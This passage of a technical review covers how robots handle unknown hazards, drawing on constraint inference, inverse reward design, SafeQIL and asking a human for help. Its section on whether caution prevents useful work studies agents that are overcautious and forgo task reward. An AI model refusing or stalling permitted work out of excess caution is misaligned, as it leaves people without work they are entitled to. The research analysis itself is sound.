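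The method was tested on five simulated robots at 70% confidence, which should keep violations below 30%. It did so for four of them, but not on a pendulum task where every method struggled. In a walking task, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, the robot earned more reward with 300 demonstrations than with 100, while violations stayed below 20%. If the reward is too low at the required confidence, the engineer knows to collect more demonstrations.

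Subramanian and colleagues found that a confidence level of 70% to 80% gave the best balance in their tests. However, a single level can't suit both a puddle and a lava field, because the robot needs to be surer when the possible harm is greater. If the detour takes two steps and the harm is equivalent to 1,000 steps, the robot should be 99.8% sure that the patch is permitted before crossing it. If the harm is equivalent to four steps, 50% is enough.

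### Permitting whatever is not known to be forbidden

The loosest policy is to cross unless there is a known rule against it. The robot never makes an unnecessary detour, but it may break rules it doesn't know about. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* includes an agent that follows this policy and maximises reward alone. In four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, its average safety cost per episode ranged from 49 to 392. The human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero in all four.

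Methods that learn constraints can end up with the same policy when a hazard is rarely tempting. At Scobee and Sastry's threshold for adding a constraint, the patch remains permitted. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threshold and suggests setting it between 0.01 and 2. Forbidding the patch would improve the fit by only 0.006 per demonstration, so this method would permit the patch at every setting in that range.

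Such methods can also be too strict elsewhere on the same map. In one experiment, some experts preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could enter the water. Across 50 datasets, the algorithm found about 95% of the forbidden cells. It also wrongly forbade about 2% of the permitted ones, including some ordinary cells that neither group had visited. The threshold doesn't account for harm, so lowering it to catch a rare but serious hazard would also forbid more harmless cells.

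### Inverse reward design

Research on planning around unknown hazards predates most of this work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass but forgets that there might be lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written gives lava no penalty and drives through it.

In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants on the maps she had in mind. Suppose her true reward gives each terrain a weight. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like on the training map:

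P(written reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward on the training map),

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. There is no lava on the training map, so every possible weight for lava leads to the same behaviour there. Her reward is therefore evidence about dirt and grass but not about lava, and the weight for lava stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

The robot then samples possible weights and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If the weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the robot goes around the lava because the worst case is −10. If it maximised expected reward instead, it would drive through, because the average weight is zero.

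Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, including when it had no separate label for lava and saw only 50 numerical features for each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the cautious robot then had to infer its uncertainty from behaviour planned on already classified terrain, which is harder. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. A task automaton has a similar weakness if its labelling function labels lava as a charger.

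Planning for the worst case ignores how probable that case is. If the patch has a 0.1% probability of being forbidden, a sample of 100 sets of weights has a 10% chance of including at least one that forbids it, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Whether the robot goes around the patch could therefore depend on the sample size, which an engineer might choose only to save computing time.

The robot's behaviour also depends on what the planner compares each path with. If it compares them with staying put, the robot tends not to move when the rewards are very uncertain. Comparing them with typical behaviour on the training map worked best in the researchers' tests, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. They also note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and propose asking the designer about such cases.

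Later work extends both parts of the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference to learn actively from the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also favours actions whose possible rewards vary little. *Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning* applies the idea to demonstrations and finds a policy that is robust to uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted.

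### Does caution prevent useful work?

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may never finish its task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026) proposes SafeQIL, an algorithm that is meant to prevent this by evaluating each state separately instead of rejecting a whole trajectory because of one unfamiliar step.

SafeQIL uses a neural network to estimate the probability φ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent learns mostly from the task reward in familiar states and mostly from a penalty of ln φ in unfamiliar ones. This penalty is −0.1 at φ = 0.9 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above a comparable demonstrated action. The agent can still pass through an unfamiliar state if it leads back to familiar ones.

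Each method learned from 40 human demonstrations per task. The table compares SafeQIL with the agent that maximises reward alone and with VICRL, which keeps a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the safety cost.

| Task | Reward only | SafeQIL | VICRL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 24.3, 0 |
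| Press a button | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost in every task, by between 30% and 92% compared with the agent that maximised reward alone, but it also earned much less reward. On the button task, the researchers conclude that VICRL fails because it is too cautious, while SafeQIL offers a better compromise. However, SafeQIL's reward on that task was negative, and its cost varied widely between the three training runs, averaging 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

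Whether the compromise is better depends on how much harm each unit of safety cost represents. On the button task, replacing SafeQIL with VICRL would lose about 10 units of reward and avoid about 35 units of safety cost, so it would be worth doing if avoiding a unit of cost were worth more than about 0.3 units of reward. On the goal task, SafeQIL is better than ignoring safety only if avoiding a unit of cost is worth more than about 1.5 units of reward, but on the boundary task the threshold is only 0.09 units.

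Caution does prevent these algorithms from doing useful work, but people earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks without breaking any safety rules. On the pushing task, they also earned five times as much as the agent that ignored safety. Much of the lost reward therefore seems to come from what the algorithms failed to learn, rather than from the rules themselves. One likely reason is that SafeQIL penalises states for being unfamiliar, so it can give a harmless shortcut the same penalty as a dangerous one.

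### Asking a person

If crossing and going around are both bad options, the robot can ask someone. Suppose the detour takes 200 steps and the patch has a 10% probability of being forbidden, in which case crossing does harm equivalent to 1,000 steps. The expected harm from crossing is 100 steps, so crossing is better than the detour. If a person can say for certain whether the patch is forbidden, the robot will need the detour only 10% of the time, for an average of 20 steps. The answer is therefore worth up to 80 steps of the person's and the robot's time.

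In general, a reliable answer is worth

min(p × h, c) − p × c.

With the original two-step detour and a 1% probability that the prohibition exists, asking would save the robot just under two steps on average, so it shouldn't interrupt anyone about a single trip. If it will make the same trip 100 times, asking would save about 198 steps on average.

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and tells the robot that the patch is fine. The probability that it is forbidden falls from 10% to about 0.6%, so the expected harm of crossing is nearly six steps. The robot should now cross to avoid the 200-step detour, but still go around if the detour takes only two steps.

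A robot in a changing environment could end up asking about every new tile. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent can ask less often over time, even when some mistakes are permanent and there are infinitely many possible states. Their agent asks a mentor and applies what it learns to similar states. Both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the time the agent spends acting. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, an agent that asked 100 in its first 10,000 steps would have asked only 1,000 after a million.

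This depends on the agent recognising which states are similar. A robot that learns it may cross one shiny floor might conclude that it may also cross a floor that is shiny because it is wet.
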